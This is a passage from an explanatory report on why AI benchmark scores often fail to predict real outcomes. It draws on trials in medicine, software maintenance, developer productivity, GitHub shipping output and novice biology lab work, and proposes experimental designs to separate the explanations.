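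Doctors can also fail to benefit from a capable system. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and worse than the AI did alone. In another, doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and the model alone did better than both groups. Lack of medical knowledge is therefore probably not the only reason people make poor use of a model's advice.

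### Code that passes the tests

A natural outside standard for coding benchmarks is whether a project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code, would accept a model's patch. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

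The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time got an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the models' benchmark scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates.

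The adjustment is itself uncertain. With 47 patches, the standard error of the 68% is

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 47) = 0.068

or about 7 points. Within two standard errors, the model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% could have an adjusted score anywhere from about 42% to 63%. METR's published intervals leave out this source of error.

The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others failed to fix the fault or broke something else, which means the tests were too lenient. OpenAI's first audit of SWE-bench revealed little about lenient tests. This study adds some evidence, though it covers only 95 of the 500 problems.

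METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. METR expects better instructions could fix many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use, and may have recognised some of the old human patches.

### Trials with experienced developers

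A model that can write a good patch does not necessarily save programmers time. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) describes the evidence on productivity as mixed, even though leading models now get near-perfect scores on established coding benchmarks.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed real tasks in projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each of 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was

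S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. The estimate was +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. At the time, the best models could solve between 40% and 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

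Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects very well, the projects were large, and the models lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The models were also unreliable, with developers accepting fewer than 44% of their suggestions, and the developers expected too much of AI. Most of these conditions would not apply to someone starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code, so the trial doesn't show that AI slowed down programmers in general.

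METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports estimates of −18% for ten of the original developers (interval from −38% to +9%) and −4% for 47 new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

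When developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up, the measured time saving can be smaller than the true one. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20%. If the developer withholds two of the four, AI saves time on only two of the remaining eight tasks, and the measured saving is 12.5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit.

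Asking people how much AI helps them avoids this problem, but their answers may be wrong. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. These estimates could be right even if tasks took longer, because work can become more valuable without getting faster. But the developers in the first trial misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group METR looked at.

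### From code written to software used

Even if AI speeds up coding, the benefit may be lost before anyone uses the software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week of the previous year. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended.

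| Type of output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes. In their model, the output of each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human effort, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. If the two have equal weight, a simplified version of one stage is

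output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Starting with both at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26% unless people also put in more effort.

The study also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

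Nobody assigned the tools at random, so some developers may have adopted them just as they were starting a busy project. Demirer and colleagues found no such pattern in the weeks before adoption, and they checked their method on coding tools without AI. Their measures also capture little about quality and leave out most of companies' internal software. Still, a benchmark like SWE-bench tests a model on work near the beginning of this chain, so a large gain in score could be real yet bring only a small gain in finished software.

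### Novices in a biology laboratory

Governments and AI companies use written biology tests to judge whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether access to models helped 153 people with little laboratory experience do the practical work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. The second group also got access to GPT-5 after OpenAI released it partway through the study.

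The researchers had chosen these models for their results on written tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test and a set of questions about laboratory protocols. On tests like these, the best models had already outperformed experts. In the laboratory, 4 of the 77 participants who had language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

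So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to succeed. With the success rate they found, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The models look more useful when partial progress is counted. The group with language models had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In growing cells, the task where the models seemed to help most, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059 on a one-sided test). A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, but the interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect. The researchers chose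 that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. The models also often gave wrong answers in a task that required analysing DNA sequences, although their step-by-step instructions for growing cells were usable.

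The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, was one of the trial's two funders, and its members have an interest in evidence that their models are safe. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main comparison in advance. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since later models and more skilled users might do better.

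### Where better scores went with better results

Outcomes have sometimes improved along with scores. In METR's study of maintainers, newer models passed more of the tests and wrote more patches that the maintainers would accept. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects for later generations of tools, and the effects changed around the time of major model launches. METR also believes, based partly on conversations with participants, that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

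All of these comparisons are between older and newer models. *One Capability or Many?* found that newer models tend to do better on almost everything, so a model's release date might have predicted these improvements as well as its score did. Comparing models with similar release dates or scores is a harder test. In the maintainers' study, 61 of GPT-5's patches passed the tests, as did 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released shortly afterwards. Despite these similar scores, the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

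The size of an improvement was also hard to predict from scores. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of patches that passed rose from 51 to 60, but the number that maintainers would accept barely rose. Between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, only three more patches passed, but code quality improved. METR also found weak evidence that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrank to 4.1 points a year when METR included only the models that had been the best at their release.

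### Telling the explanations apart

When a high score does not lead to a good outcome, there are three possible explanations. The benchmark may have missed part of the capability, which calls for a better test. People may have failed to draw the capability out and need better training or a better interface. Or the outcome may depend on something else, in which case the surrounding work needs to change.

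An experiment can separate them by giving the same real task to several groups, including a control group without the model.

| Who attempts the task | What a poor result would suggest |
|---|---|
| The model alone | The benchmark missed part of the capability |
| People using the model, where the model alone does well | People could not draw out the capability or did not act on the advice |
| People advised by an expert through the same chat window | The outcome depends on something that written advice does not supply |

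The Oxford trial had the first two groups and a control. The models alone averaged 94.9% at naming conditions, so most of the loss occurred between the model and the user. They averaged only 56.3% at choosing a course of action, so even users who followed the models' best advice perfectly would have been wrong nearly half the time. Here the exam also left out part of the task, because MedQA asks mainly for a diagnosis or a treatment, while a person at home has to decide whether to call an ambulance.

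The biology trial separates the explanations less clearly, because a language model can't do laboratory work alone and no group could write to an expert. If novices with an expert's written advice had also finished only 6% of the time, the obstacle would probably have been manual skill or lack of time. If many more of them had finished, the problem would have been the models' advice or how the novices asked for it. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. This is weak evidence that the models didn't help, because people may use a model more when they are struggling.

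In software, METR could rerun the models with instructions about each project's conventions. If the maintainers then accepted many more patches, the models were already able to write acceptable ones, but the original set-up didn't get them to do it. Patches that still failed to fix the fault would be evidence that the tests are inadequate. Neither result would explain why so much extra code leads to so few extra releases, because that depends on how quickly people can review the code.

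These designs explain a gap for one model. To find out whether scores forecast outcomes, researchers would have to assign people at random to several models with different scores, preferably models released at about the same time. The differences to detect may be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 43% to 48% in correct decisions, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

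7.84 × (0.43 × 0.57 + 0.48 × 0.52) / 0.05² = 1,550

responses for each model, where 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84. The Oxford trial had 600. Fewer would be enough if researchers tested many models and asked only whether outcomes tended to rise with scores, without needing to separate each model from the next.
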